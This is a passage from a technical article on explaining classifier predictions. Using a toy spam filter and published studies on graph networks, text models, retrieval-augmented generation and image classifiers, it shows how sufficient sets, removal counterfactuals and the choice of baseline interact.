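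Ramon and colleagues do not give a cause, but the most likely one is that the network classified the empty input as positive. They ranked the test inputs by score and labelled enough of the top ones positive to match the share of positives in the training data, which was about 37% for Flickr. This procedure can set the threshold below the empty input's score. The linear model for the same data seems not to have had the problem, since SEDC explained all of its positive predictions.

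If this is the cause, the rule of explaining only non-default classes works only if someone has checked which class is the default, which takes one run of the model on the empty input. A class can be the default even if it is rare or is the one people care about.

### Graph networks that recognise only one class

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Graph neural networks can classify whole graphs, and the explanation is usually a subgraph, some of the graph's nodes and edges. To test explanation methods, researchers often build artificial graphs, each containing a small pattern, or motif, that determines its class. They then check whether the explanation contains the motif.

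*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) criticises tests that compare explanations with a ground truth. One of its objections, as summarised in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), uses the example of a network trained to distinguish graphs with motif A from graphs with motif B. The network can learn to predict A by default, through a bias term, and to predict B only when it finds motif B. It then never uses motif A, so any explanation that gives motif A as the network's reason is wrong.

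*DT+GNN* (2022), which builds graph networks out of decision trees so that people can see how they make each prediction, gives an example. On one dataset, the network had to tell whether a graph contained a house (a square with a triangle on top) or a cycle. It learned to recognize only houses and treated cycles as "not houses".

For such a network, a graph with a cycle is like message B. Removing nodes or edges from a graph without a house cannot create one, so every subgraph is still "not a house". The sufficient set is therefore empty, and no removal counterfactual exists. A test that scores explanations against the planted motif would give full marks to a method that reports the cycle, even though the network does not use it, and no marks to a method that correctly reports nothing.

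According to the same summary of Faber and colleagues' work, these tests can mislead in two other ways. A simple rule that ignores the network, such as always picking the nearest nodes, may happen to cover the motif and score well. If the network classifies badly, an explanation may miss the motif because the network did not detect it either. Faber and colleagues therefore recommend artificial datasets for which people know what a correct explanation should contain.

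### Graph explanations that are arbitrary

Some graph networks produce their own explanations. One part of the network selects a subgraph, and another part predicts the class from that subgraph alone. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied the training objectives of several popular networks of this kind. They assume that the network is perfectly accurate and that it either selects a part of the graph or leaves it out, with nothing in between. They prove that training then reaches its optimum exactly when the network always selects a smallest subgraph with the same class as the whole graph. They call such a subgraph a trivial explanation. It corresponds to a sufficient set of features.

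The main example is a classifier that checks whether every node has at least one edge. Suppose a graph has three nodes, with an edge between nodes 1 and 2, while node 3 is isolated. The classifier outputs "no", and a person would expect node 3 to be the explanation. But node 1 is also isolated when taken alone, because removing node 2 removes the edge between them. Each of the three nodes is therefore an equally good trivial explanation. Unlike message B, this graph gets a non-empty explanation, but the choice of node is arbitrary.

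Trivial explanations can also fail to distinguish two classifiers. Azzolin and colleagues compare the classifier above with one that checks only whether the graph has any edge. Any single edge is a trivial explanation for both classifiers when they both answer "yes", and any single node is one when they both answer "no". Someone could collect explanations for every graph on which the two classifiers agree and still not know which classifier produced them.

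A prime implicant explanation avoids some of these problems with a stricter test. The selected subgraph must keep the class whichever other parts of the graph are added back, and no smaller part of it may pass the same test. In the three-node example, node 1 fails because adding node 2 and the edge changes the answer to "yes". Node 3 stays isolated whatever else is added, so it passes and is the only prime implicant.

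For message C, this test gives {invoice, meeting}, as the robust version of sufficiency did. For message B and the cycle graph, the empty set still passes because no combination of their parts has a different class.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that trivial explanations are always prime implicants when the classifier looks for a motif, such as a house, and finds it. Similarly, Martens and Provost chose to explain why a page is adult but not why it isn't. For other tasks, Azzolin and colleagues note that prime implicants can be very large and too hard to compute. They propose adding a second, simpler part to the network that learns readable rules for properties that don't depend on motifs. On three artificial and five real datasets, the combined networks performed at least as well as existing ones.

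### Questions shortened to one word

Neural text models can keep a prediction even when almost nothing is left of the input. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* using input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word, the one whose removal lowers the model's confidence least, for as long as the prediction stays the same. To find even shorter inputs, they also considered several of the least important words as candidates for removal at each step.

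Feng and colleagues used three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question about a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

Input reduction left an average of 2.3 words in SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 in SNLI. In one SQuAD example, the model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments". When the question was reduced to "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

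Crowd workers did much worse with the shortened inputs on most tasks. The last column below shows how they did after Feng and colleagues had retrained the models to correct the problem:

| Task | Human accuracy, full input (%) | Shortened input (%) | Shortened input after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, "follows" | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, "neither" | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
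| SNLI, "contradicts" | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers. Accuracy hardly fell for "neither", perhaps because the crowd workers also had a default class and chose "neither" when a sentence contained very little information.

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence, because training rewards a model for being confident about real sentences but doesn't train it to be uncertain about meaningless ones. They found similar results at earlier stages of training, so stopping sooner would not have helped. The problem also wasn't limited to one network, since a model with a different design made the same prediction on 81.3% of the shortened SNLI inputs.

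Input reduction searches for a sufficient set, and its baseline for SQuAD is the full paragraph with an empty question. Running the model on this baseline would show whether its answer depends on the leftover word "did". If the model still answers "Colorado Springs experiments", the sufficient set is empty and "did" is only where the search stopped. If it gives another answer, the model does depend on "did".

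To correct the problem, Feng and colleagues retrained the models to be as unsure as possible about the shortened inputs while still answering the full ones correctly. Accuracy on full inputs stayed almost the same. The shortened questions in SQuAD grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and one that had been cut to "did" was now cut to "spend Astor money on ?". Retraining on randomly shortened inputs did not help.

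This approach changes the model, so the new explanations describe the retrained model. A simple model may also be unable to make an uncertain prediction for an empty input without changing other decisions. For the second spam filter to do so, its constant would have to rise from −1.0 to 0. Message B would then have an explanation, because removing "invoice" would make it spam. But five of the 12 messages that were not spam, including C, would now be spam. The neural networks in Feng and colleagues' tests were flexible enough to avoid this trade-off.

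### Answers that don't need the retrieved documents

Feng and colleagues shortened the questions in SQuAD and kept the paragraphs. Many explanations of language models now keep the question and shorten the accompanying text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents related to a question and adds them to the model's input. A tool can explain the answer by removing some of these documents and checking whether the answer changes.

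*RAGE Against the Machine* (2024) presents a tool of this kind. It looks for small sets of sources whose removal changes the answer and tests whether reordering the sources also changes it. Since the number of combinations grows quickly, it tries the most important changes first.

The baseline here is the question without any documents, and the default class is the answer the model gives from its training alone. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, the system retrieves an encyclopedia article, and the model answers "Canberra". It would almost certainly give the same answer without the article. The sufficient set is then empty, and removing the article doesn't explain the answer.

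As with message C, removing a document may still change the answer. Suppose the system also retrieves a travel blog that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital. The model might answer "Canberra" with both documents, "Sydney" with only the blog, and "Canberra" with neither. The article is then a removal counterfactual, because removing it leaves only the blog and changes the answer to "Sydney". A tool that looked only for a sufficient set would report that no document was needed.

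An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the model ignored the documents. It may have copied "Canberra" from the article when the article was there, and relied on its training when it wasn't. "Free" and "prize" overlapped in the same way in the first spam message, and removing both words revealed their role. A tool can't remove both possible sources here, because one of them is the model's training, which isn't part of the input.

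Scores can show that documents provided to a model influenced its response, even if the model would still prefer the same answer without them. *ContextCite* (2024) uses the probability that the model would generate the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a response has three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its probability is 0.73. If each token's probability falls to 0.8 without the documents, the response's probability falls to 0.51, so the documents made the response more likely.

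As with attributions for a spam decision, though, a high score for a source does not mean that the answer depended on it.

*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) uses if-then rules instead. A rule states what the model answers whenever certain sources are kept or left out. For the question about Australia, with only the article retrieved, a rule could state that the model answers "Canberra" with or without it. This shows the user that the answer does not depend on the article, whereas a counterfactual search would return nothing.

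A developer can run each question again without the documents and count how many answers stay the same. The share is likely to be high for well-known facts and low for questions about a company's private files. The developer also has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so an answer may change between runs even with the same documents. Repeating the original run a few times shows how much the answers vary for this reason alone.

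## Freezing features and limiting how many are removed

Restricting the search can keep it from returning an empty sufficient set, without changing the model or the baseline input. The user can freeze some features, limit how many the search may remove, or accept only explanations whose removal changes the class.

### Holding some features at their original values

Let F be the set of frozen features, which keep their original values throughout the search. The emptiest input the search can reach is then keep(F), which takes the place of the baseline input in the definition:

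sufficient set given F: a smallest S outside F such that class(keep(F ∪ S)) = class(x)

If keep(F) has the same class as x, this set is empty too, so freezing helps only when keep(F) has a different class.

Message C contains "prize", "winner", "invoice" and "meeting" and scores −0.2, so it is classified as not spam. With "prize" and "winner" frozen, keep(F) scores −1.0 + 1.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is spam. Adding "invoice" lowers this to 0.3 and adding "meeting" lowers it to 0.7, so neither word alone restores the original prediction. Adding both gives −0.2, so the sufficient set is {invoice, meeting}.

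The attributions also change. Measured from keep(F), they are −0.9 for "invoice", −0.5 for "meeting" and 0 for the frozen words. Their total is −1.4, in the direction of "not spam", whereas the total measured from the empty message was +0.8.

Message B, with "winner" and "invoice", gains nothing. Freezing "winner" gives −0.2 and freezing "invoice" gives −1.9, and both inputs are not spam.

No other choice of F could have worked for B, because freezing F and removing the rest is itself a removal, and no removal changes B's class. A useful F exists exactly when some removal changes the class, that is, when a removal counterfactual exists. Of the filter's 12 non-spam messages, freezing can help with only the 4 that contain "prize".

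For those 4 messages, the new sufficient set adds information that the removal counterfactual leaves out. The message with "prize", "invoice" and "meeting" is classified as spam only if both "invoice" and "meeting" are removed. With "prize" frozen, the score starts at 0.4, and adding either word alone is enough to keep the message out of the spam folder, because "invoice" lowers the score to −0.5 and "meeting" lowers it to −0.1, both below the threshold.

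### How the choice of frozen features steers the answer

The result for C depends heavily on what the user freezes:

| Frozen words | Score of keep(F) | Sufficient set given F |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1.0 | ∅ |
| winner | −0.2 | ∅ |
| prize | 0.4 | {invoice} or {meeting} |
| prize, winner | 1.2 | {invoice, meeting} |
| prize, winner, invoice | 0.3 | {meeting} |
| prize, winner, meeting | 0.7 | {invoice} |

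Someone who wanted to attribute the prediction to "invoice" alone could freeze the other three words and get {invoice}. That explanation would be correct, but only for a comparison in which "meeting" always stays in the message. The report should state F so that readers can see this restriction. With "prize" and "winner" frozen, for example, it could read: "Given that the message contains 'prize' and 'winner', the words 'invoice' and 'meeting' kept it out of the spam folder."

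For a linear model, a rule can replace the user's judgement by freezing every feature that counts against the predicted class. In a message classified as not spam, these are the words with positive weights. keep(F) then has the highest score that any removal can reach, so this F works whenever any F does. With a nonlinear model, a word may count for spam in one message and against it in another, so the rule no longer has a clear meaning.

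Users who choose F themselves may already need to know a good deal. Kelly and Chockler (2025) make this point in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* about a variant of LIME that lets users constrain the search. They write that choosing the constraints is hard and takes some knowledge of how the model works and what the explanation should be.

The task sometimes suggests which features to freeze. Feng and colleagues in effect froze the paragraph when they shortened the questions in SQuAD, and tools that remove retrieved documents freeze the user's question. Neither choice guarantees that the model's answer on keep(F) differs from its original prediction.

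### Features that people cannot change

Most tools that let users freeze features do so because some features cannot be changed in real life. farbodr (2023) requested this option for the Python library mlxtend in *create_counterfactual enhancements (minimization method and fixed features)*. The request was for use with health data, because patients cannot change some of their health conditions. Freezing those conditions keeps the tool from giving useless advice.

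The two purposes can require freezing different features. Suppose a company's billing software puts "invoice" in every message. A sender who wants to know what to change in C should freeze "invoice", and the search then returns {meeting} as the removal counterfactual. But keep({invoice}) scores −1.9, so the sufficient set is still empty. A non-empty sufficient set requires freezing "prize", which the sender could easily delete.

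In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) freeze parts of an image to test whether changing one anatomical structure is enough to alter the prediction. A clinician can mark the region where pixels may change, and the rest of the image stays as it was. Their method gives the pixels new values taken from other scans, so it is not limited to removal.

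### Actual causes and clause AC2

Joseph Halpern's definition of an actual cause also holds some variables at their original values. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give it in three clauses. The fact that the variables X have the values x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- AC1: X does have the values x, and the outcome does occur.
- AC2: Some other values of X would prevent the outcome while a set of other variables W, which may be empty, stays at its actual values.
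- AC3: No smaller part of X satisfies AC2.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate AC2 with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. If we remove only her throw, Billy's rock shatters the bottle instead, so her throw appears to have no effect. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is an actual cause.

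Freezing matters in the rock-throwing example because one variable depends on another, so taking away Suzy's throw lets Billy's rock hit. The words in a spam filter do not depend on each other, so deleting "invoice" from C leaves "prize", "winner" and "meeting" in place whether or not W includes them. When the inputs are independent and feed directly into the output, Kelly and Chockler therefore treat AC2 as equivalent to its special case with an empty W.

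So AC2 is a precedent for freezing, but it does not help with message B, because a removal counterfactual already keeps every other feature at its original value. Freezing affects sufficient sets because the search for them removes everything else. But AC2 also allows changes other than removal. Under it, the absence of "prize" is an actual cause of B's class, since adding the word would raise the score to 0.3.

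Earlier versions of the definition did not require W to keep its actual values. Halpern added this requirement in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) and proved that anything that is part of a cause under the new, stricter version is also a cause under the two earlier ones. An explainer that freezes features needs the same rule. If it froze "prize" as present in B, the message would be spam before the search removed anything.

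Halpern's definition requires an explanation to guarantee the outcome in every situation in a set K. The user may restrict K, a further choice that resembles the choice of F. Freezing "prize" and "winner" corresponds to restricting K to messages that contain both words. Chockler and Halpern restrict K to explain why a scan shows no tumour.

### Requiring at least one feature

A removal limit lets the search remove any feature, but caps how many it can remove at once. For removal counterfactuals, a limit such as SEDC's bound of 30 words can only rule out explanations. The limit rules out the empty set when the search is for sufficient sets.

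Suppose the spam filter's developer requires every sufficient set to keep at least one word. The single words score as follows:

| Word kept | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| prize | 0.4 | spam |
| winner | −0.2 | not spam |
| invoice | −1.9 | not spam |
| meeting | −1.5 | not spam |

C now has three smallest sufficient sets, {winner}, {invoice} and {meeting}, and B has two, {winner} and {invoice}. But "winner" is evidence for spam, and {winner} is sufficient only because the word is too weak to outweigh the filter's constant. A program that reports {winner} as the reason B is not spam is worse than one that reports nothing, because the user cannot see that anything went wrong.

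A higher minimum makes this worse. If the set must have two words, B's only sufficient set is the whole message. For C, five of the six pairs qualify (all except {prize, winner}), including {prize, meeting}, which has a score of −0.1.

### Minimal Sufficient Views

*How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) defines a view as a non-empty set of features. A view is minimal sufficient if it keeps the predicted class but removing any one of its features would change the class. Minimal Sufficient Views (MSVs) are a collection of such views that share no features, and removing all of them together must change the class. In one photograph of a cat, the method found six such views, including an ear and the stripes on the body.

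Their search divides the image into regions and repeatedly removes the one whose removal changes the score least. It stops when the next removal would change the predicted class or leave nothing. The remaining regions form one view. The search then removes that view from the original image and looks for another in the rest, repeating this as long as the model still assigns the rest to the original class.

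Neither B nor C has a minimal sufficient view under the exact definition. In B, a one-word view can lose its only word, because the empty message is still "not spam", and the two-word view can lose either word. In C, a view without "prize" stays "not spam" whatever it loses, and a view with "prize" is "not spam" after "prize" is removed.

If each word counts as a region, the search still returns answers. For B it first finds {invoice}, then {winner}. It keeps each one only because it is not allowed to empty a view. No words are then left, but the empty message still has the original class, so nothing makes the published loop stop.

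For C, the first view is the whole message. Removing "meeting" changes the score by 0.5, less than any other removal, so the search tries that first. The message is then classified as spam, and the search stops. It never tries removing "winner", which would change the score by 0.8 but keep the class. The search considers only the size of the score change and ignores its direction, so it treats a gain in confidence like a loss.

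Kawano and colleagues tested image classifiers with up to 1,000 classes and used the mean of the training images as the baseline. Each classifier assigns that baseline only one class, so the problem can affect only images predicted to be in that class. In their main test, a ResNet-101 network correctly classified 53.8% of ImageNet images with one view and 93.7% of those with ten or more. Across different networks, the average number of views had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy.

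Single explanations were less stable. The same cat photograph had three, six, seven or eight views, depending on how Kawano and colleagues divided it into regions. They advise interpreting the views of any one image cautiously.

### Fixing the size and maximising the score

The requirement to keep at least one word accepted "winner" because it only checked the class. A search that also compares scores would prefer "invoice", which gives −1.9 instead of −0.2. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, use scores in this way. They fix the share a of the image that stays visible, blur the rest, and look for the visible region with the highest score for the class:

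m_a = the mask of area a that maximises Φ(m ⊗ x)

Here m ⊗ x is the image with everything outside the mask m blurred, and Φ is the model's score for the class. The mask must also be smooth, because scattered pixels can fool a network.

An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi let the size vary and subtracted a penalty for it. The penalty is hard to choose, as the spam filter shows. Suppose the score for "not spam" is −f(x), and we subtract λ for every word kept. For C, the best set is {invoice, meeting} if λ is below 0.5, {invoice} if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the empty set if it is above 0.9. Fong and colleagues object that the penalty and the score are in different units, so it's unclear what it means to trade one for the other.

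With a fixed number of words and no penalty, the best choices are:

| Words kept | Best set for B | Score for "not spam" | Best set for C | Score for "not spam" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | 1.0 | ∅ | 1.0 |
| 1 | invoice | 1.9 | invoice | 1.9 |
| 2 | winner, invoice | 1.1 | invoice, meeting | 2.4 |
| 3 | – | – | winner, invoice, meeting | 1.6 |
| 4 | – | – | all four | 0.2 |

The one-word answers are sensible for both messages. But if the fixed size is larger than the number of words that support the class, the set has to include words that count against the class. This happens at two words for B and three for C.

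To choose the size, Fong and colleagues take the smallest area whose best mask reaches a target score Φ₀:

a* = min{a : Φ(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀}

In Fong and colleagues' experiments, the target Φ₀ is the score of the original image. For B the target would be 1.1. The empty message scores only 1.0, so the answer is {invoice}, even though B and the empty message have the same class. For C the target is 0.2, which the empty message exceeds, so the answer would again be empty. The smallest area they try is 5% of the image, so for a picture like C they would return the best 5%. The result would not show that a fully blurred picture also reached the target.

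In *What made you do this?* (2018), Carter, Mueller and colleagues call their version of sufficient sets "sufficient input subsets". According to *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), each subset must reach a chosen probability τ by itself, and the features outside all the subsets must fall below τ. For B, the probability of "not spam" is 0.750 for the message and 0.731 for the empty message. Any τ between the two gives {invoice}, with a probability of 0.870. For C, no such τ exists because the filter gives its prediction a higher probability for the empty message than for C.

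Using a target score therefore explains how confident the filter is about B. "Invoice" makes the filter more certain that B is not spam, but the filter would still classify B as not spam without it.

Fong and colleagues expected that showing more of an image would never lower the best score. This held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, but they compared only areas below a*, the smallest area that reaches the target score. If an image reaches the target at the smallest area tested, there are no smaller areas to compare, so it passes automatically.

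They also scored their method on the pointing game, which checks whether the strongest point of an explanation lies on the object. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, their method scored 88.0% with a VGG16 network, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM, a common method based on a network's internal signals. With a ResNet50 network, their method scored 88.9% and Grad-CAM scored 90.4%. The game covers only objects that appear in the picture, so it doesn't test explanations of why something is absent.

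### Explanations that must also be necessary

Requiring a removal to change the class rules out "winner" directly. Kelly and Chockler define a complete explanation as a set of pixels that keeps the class by itself and changes it when removed, with no smaller part that does both:

complete explanation: a minimal S such that class(keep(S)) = class(x) and class(keep(D∖S)) ≠ class(x)

In C, "invoice" qualifies because it scores −1.9 alone and the rest of the message scores 0.7. "Meeting" also qualifies, scoring −1.5 alone while the rest scores 0.3. "Winner" fails because C without it scores −1.0 and is still not spam. Nothing in B qualifies because no removal changes the class.

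When a linear filter assigns a message to the default class, the requirement to keep the class is redundant. An irreducible set of words whose removal makes the message spam contains only words with negative weights, and such words always score below the threshold by themselves. The complete explanations are therefore exactly the irreducible removal counterfactuals.

The requirement does matter for spam. Message A contains "prize", "winner" and "meeting", and its removal counterfactuals are {prize} and {winner}. Only {prize} is a complete explanation, because a message with only "winner" is not spam.

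Requiring necessity can also make explanations larger than people want. Chockler and Halpern describe an election in which a candidate needs one vote to win and may get three. They consider a single vote a good explanation of the victory and object to a definition under which the explanation must include all three. If all three people vote for the candidate, the complete explanation consists of all three votes, because the candidate still wins when any one vote remains.

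Kelly and Chockler acknowledge that a fully masked image may keep the original class, but they also claim that complete explanations always exist, since the whole image would qualify if nothing smaller did. That argument only works if the fully masked image has a different class, and B is a counterexample.

### What ReX measures

Kelly and Chockler built complete explanations into ReX, a tool that finds sufficient sets of pixels. ReX divides an image into four parts, masks every combination of them, and runs the model on each result. It divides the parts of successful combinations further and repeats the process from different random divisions. It uses the results to rank pixels by responsibility, a measure of how much each one influences the class. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) emphasises that ReX tests sufficiency on the model itself, unlike LIME, which relies on a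 simpler model fitted near the input.

To find a complete explanation, ReX goes down the ranking, adding each pixel to a fully masked image and masking the same pixel in the original. It stops when the first image gets the original class and the second does not. Applied to B, this procedure would end with no result, because the prediction would stay the same even after it masked both words.

Kelly and Chockler tested three networks on three collections of photographs, setting masked pixels to 0. ReX found sufficient sets that covered about 4% of the image on average, compared with about 14% when LIME ranked the pixels. They also measured 1-complete explanations, which must also match the model's original confidence. These covered about 53% of the image with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. ReX took about 6 seconds per image for two of the networks and 16 for the third.

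A sufficient set of pixels may support a class only weakly. The network classified one photograph as "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. With only the sufficient set, the confidence fell to 0.04, which was still the highest of any class. With the complete explanation it was 0.757, and removing those pixels from the photograph changed the class to "toilet seat". In another photograph, adding a few original pixels to a sufficient set for "ladybug" changed the class to a young newt.

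The results also depend on the masking value. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) states that the pixel sets from ReX are sufficient only against the baseline provided, and that nearly all the masked images differ from anything in the training data. Kelly and colleagues consider both sufficient and complete explanations less informative for medical scans classified as negative, because masking is used to locate a tumour and the model detected none in these scans.

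## Choosing a different baseline

Freezing features and limiting removals keep the search away from the baseline input without changing it. Replacing the baseline changes what removal does to each feature. "Prize", the one word that would make message B spam, is missing from both B and the empty message, so removing words from B can't add it. If the baseline contains "prize", removing the "prize" feature from B adds the word.

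### A baseline on the decision boundary

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, propose a neutral baseline that lies exactly on the model's decision boundary. (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are neural networks made of fully connected layers.) The paper starts from the decision that the model's user has to make. If a lender refuses every applicant whose estimated risk of default is above 20%, the paper calls 20% the neutrality value. An estimate of exactly 20% gives the lender no reason to choose either way, so Izzo and colleagues consider an input with this output a natural stand-in for missing information.

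Attributions measured from a neutral baseline relate to the decision as well as the score. They still add up to f(x) − f(b), but f(b) is now the threshold, so the total is how far the input's score is above or below the threshold, and its sign matches the class. For message C, which contains "prize", "winner", "invoice" and "meeting", the total is −0.2, compared with a misleading +0.8 when measured from the empty message. If the lender moves the cutoff to 15%, the baseline has to move too, and the attributions change with it.

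Sufficient sets need an extra rule, because the classifier still assigns a class to an input on the boundary. The spam filter requires a score above 0 for spam, so an input that scores exactly 0 is "not spam", and the empty set would again be sufficient for every non-spam message. To avoid this, a program has to treat a score of 0 as undecided and accept a set for a non-spam message only if it brings the score below 0.

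### Choosing among infinitely many neutral baselines

None of the filter's 16 possible messages scores exactly 0, so a neutral baseline has to contain fractions of words. If each feature can be any number from 0 to 1, the baseline only has to satisfy

1.4·prize + 0.8·winner − 0.9·invoice − 0.5·meeting = 1

This equation has four unknowns and infinitely many solutions, and two neutral baselines can attribute the −0.2 to different words. One baseline has the first three words at 1 and "meeting" at 0.6. C differs from it only in "meeting", which therefore gets the whole −0.2. Another has "meeting" at 1 and "invoice" at 7/9, so "invoice" gets the whole −0.2.

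Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice with what they call fair baselines. They start with a single-layer model, in which each feature pushes the output in only one direction. A number p between 0 and 1 then determines the whole baseline. Each feature with a positive weight is set to its p-quantile, the value that a share p of the data falls below, and each feature with a negative weight is set to its (1 − p)-quantile. The model's output is lowest at p = 0 and highest at p = 1. If it changes continuously in between, some p must give exactly the neutrality value. Their algorithm raises p from 0 in small steps until the output is close enough to that value.

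For the spam filter, suppose that the values of each feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the p-quantile is simply p. The score is then −1.0 + 2.2p − 1.4(1 − p) = 3.6p − 2.4, which is 0 when p is 2/3. The fair baseline has "prize" and "winner" at 2/3, and "invoice" and "meeting" at 1/3. Measured from it, the attributions are (rounded):

| Message | prize | winner | invoice | meeting | Total |
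|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.93 | +0.27 | −0.60 | +0.17 | −1.1 |
| C | +0.47 | +0.27 | −0.60 | −0.33 | −0.2 |

B contains only "winner" and "invoice", so its largest attribution belongs to a word that isn't in it. B also now has a removal counterfactual, because replacing its values for "prize" and "invoice" with the baseline's raises the score from −1.1 to 0.43, which is spam. Some messages still have no such counterfactual. In a message with only "invoice" and "meeting", all four features count against spam relative to this baseline, so removing them all raises the score only to 0. This leaves the filter undecided, and no removal produces a spam prediction.

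No real message matches a baseline that gives the word "prize" a value of two thirds. This hardly matters for a linear filter, because the baseline's score equals the average score over messages in which "prize" appears two thirds of the time and each other word appears at its own baseline fraction. A neural network's output for an average input can differ from its average output, so the fractions can't be interpreted this way. The proof that a fair baseline exists also assumes continuous features, which excludes features that are either present or absent. The method also picks each feature's quantile separately, so it can produce a combination of values that never occurs in the data.

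Networks with several layers need many baselines at once. Izzo and colleagues treat each node as a small single-layer model and work backwards from the output to find the values each layer must have to produce a neutral result. They copy nodes so that each copy feeds only one node in the next layer. For a network with one output and two hidden layers of ten nodes each, this gives 100 baselines, and a third layer of ten raises the number to 1,000. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

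### How well the neutral baseline did in tests

Izzo and colleagues compared their baseline with four others: zero, the average, random draws from the data, and the data point furthest from the input. They used 100 synthetic datasets with five independent features, and records of 29,351 credit card clients, some of whom had defaulted.

One test removed features and tracked how far the model's log-odds were from zero, the value at which it gives both classes equal probability. The neutral baseline was the only one for which this distance fell steadily to zero on all the data. The steady fall is more informative than reaching zero, which is largely expected because replacing every feature with a neutral value should produce a neutral output.

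The other test was ROAR, which replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with their averages, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs. Because ROAR requires retraining, Izzo and colleagues cut the credit data to about 300 clients. Baselines drawn at random from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data. Izzo and colleagues conclude that the two methods rank features about equally well. So someone who only wants a ranking may gain little from a neutral baseline, whose main advantage is that the attribution totals are measured from the threshold.

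A threshold can also be chosen to suit the baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains models that predict physical quantities, which have no natural decision boundary. One of its tests places a threshold halfway between the model's outputs for the baseline and the original input, so the two inputs always fall on different sides unless their outputs are equal. If a classifier already has a threshold, moving it to the halfway point changes the question. For C, the halfway point between −1.0 and −0.2 is −0.6, and either "prize" or "winner" alone is enough to pass it. These words explain why C looks more like spam than an empty message does, but the recipient wanted to know why C is not spam.

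### Comparing with a case from the other class

A baseline can also be a real input that the model puts in the other class. Message A, which the model classifies as spam, is C without "invoice". With A as the baseline, "invoice" gets an attribution of −0.9 and the other three words get 0, so "invoice" accounts for the whole gap between A's score of 0.7 and C's score of −0.2. {invoice} is also the sufficient set and the removal counterfactual.

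This works for B too. The spam message closest to B contains "prize", "winner" and "invoice" and scores 0.3. B differs only in lacking "prize", so that absence gets the whole score difference of −1.4. With any baseline from the other class, the sufficient set can't be empty, a removal counterfactual always exists, and the attributions' total has the right sign.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a method called Counterfactual SHAP. For each input, the method finds the 100 nearest training examples with a different prediction. It then calculates Shapley values by replacing removed features with values from these examples and averaging the output. It also gives each feature a direction, which shows whether the comparison cases have higher or lower values on average. With Shapley values alone, a rejected applicant may learn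 that account age matters most but not whether a higher or lower value would help.

The attributions for C show how much depends on the comparison:

| C compared with | prize | winner | invoice | meeting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the empty message | +1.4 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| message A | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| C without "meeting" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| the average of these two spam messages | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.25 | −0.7 |
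| the average of all four spam messages | 0 | +0.2 | −0.675 | −0.375 | −0.85 |

All five rows are correct. The first explains why C's score differs from that of a message with no listed words, and the last explains why it differs from that of a typical spam message. C without "meeting" and A are equally close to C, so a method that used only the nearest example would have to pick one arbitrarily. Averaging over both avoids this choice, but it hides that removing either word would be enough. With more than two classes, someone also has to decide which other class to compare with.

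Albini and colleagues argue that people refused a loan want to be compared with similar people who were accepted. An applicant with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with home-owners who have banked there for decades. In one of their artificial examples, a feature appears to make rejection less likely when the applicant is compared with the whole training set, but it is the main reason for the rejection when the applicant is compared with similar accepted applicants. A developer who wants to know how the model treats this applicant relative to everyone might still prefer to use the whole training set.

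### Testing whether the comparison helps applicants

To measure the benefit, Albini and colleagues simulated people acting on their explanations. A simulated applicant changes only the few features that count most towards rejection, moving each one in the suggested direction until the model accepts the application. They measured the applicant's effort by how far the applicant has to move relative to other people. Going from the median income to the 60th percentile, for example, counts as 0.1.

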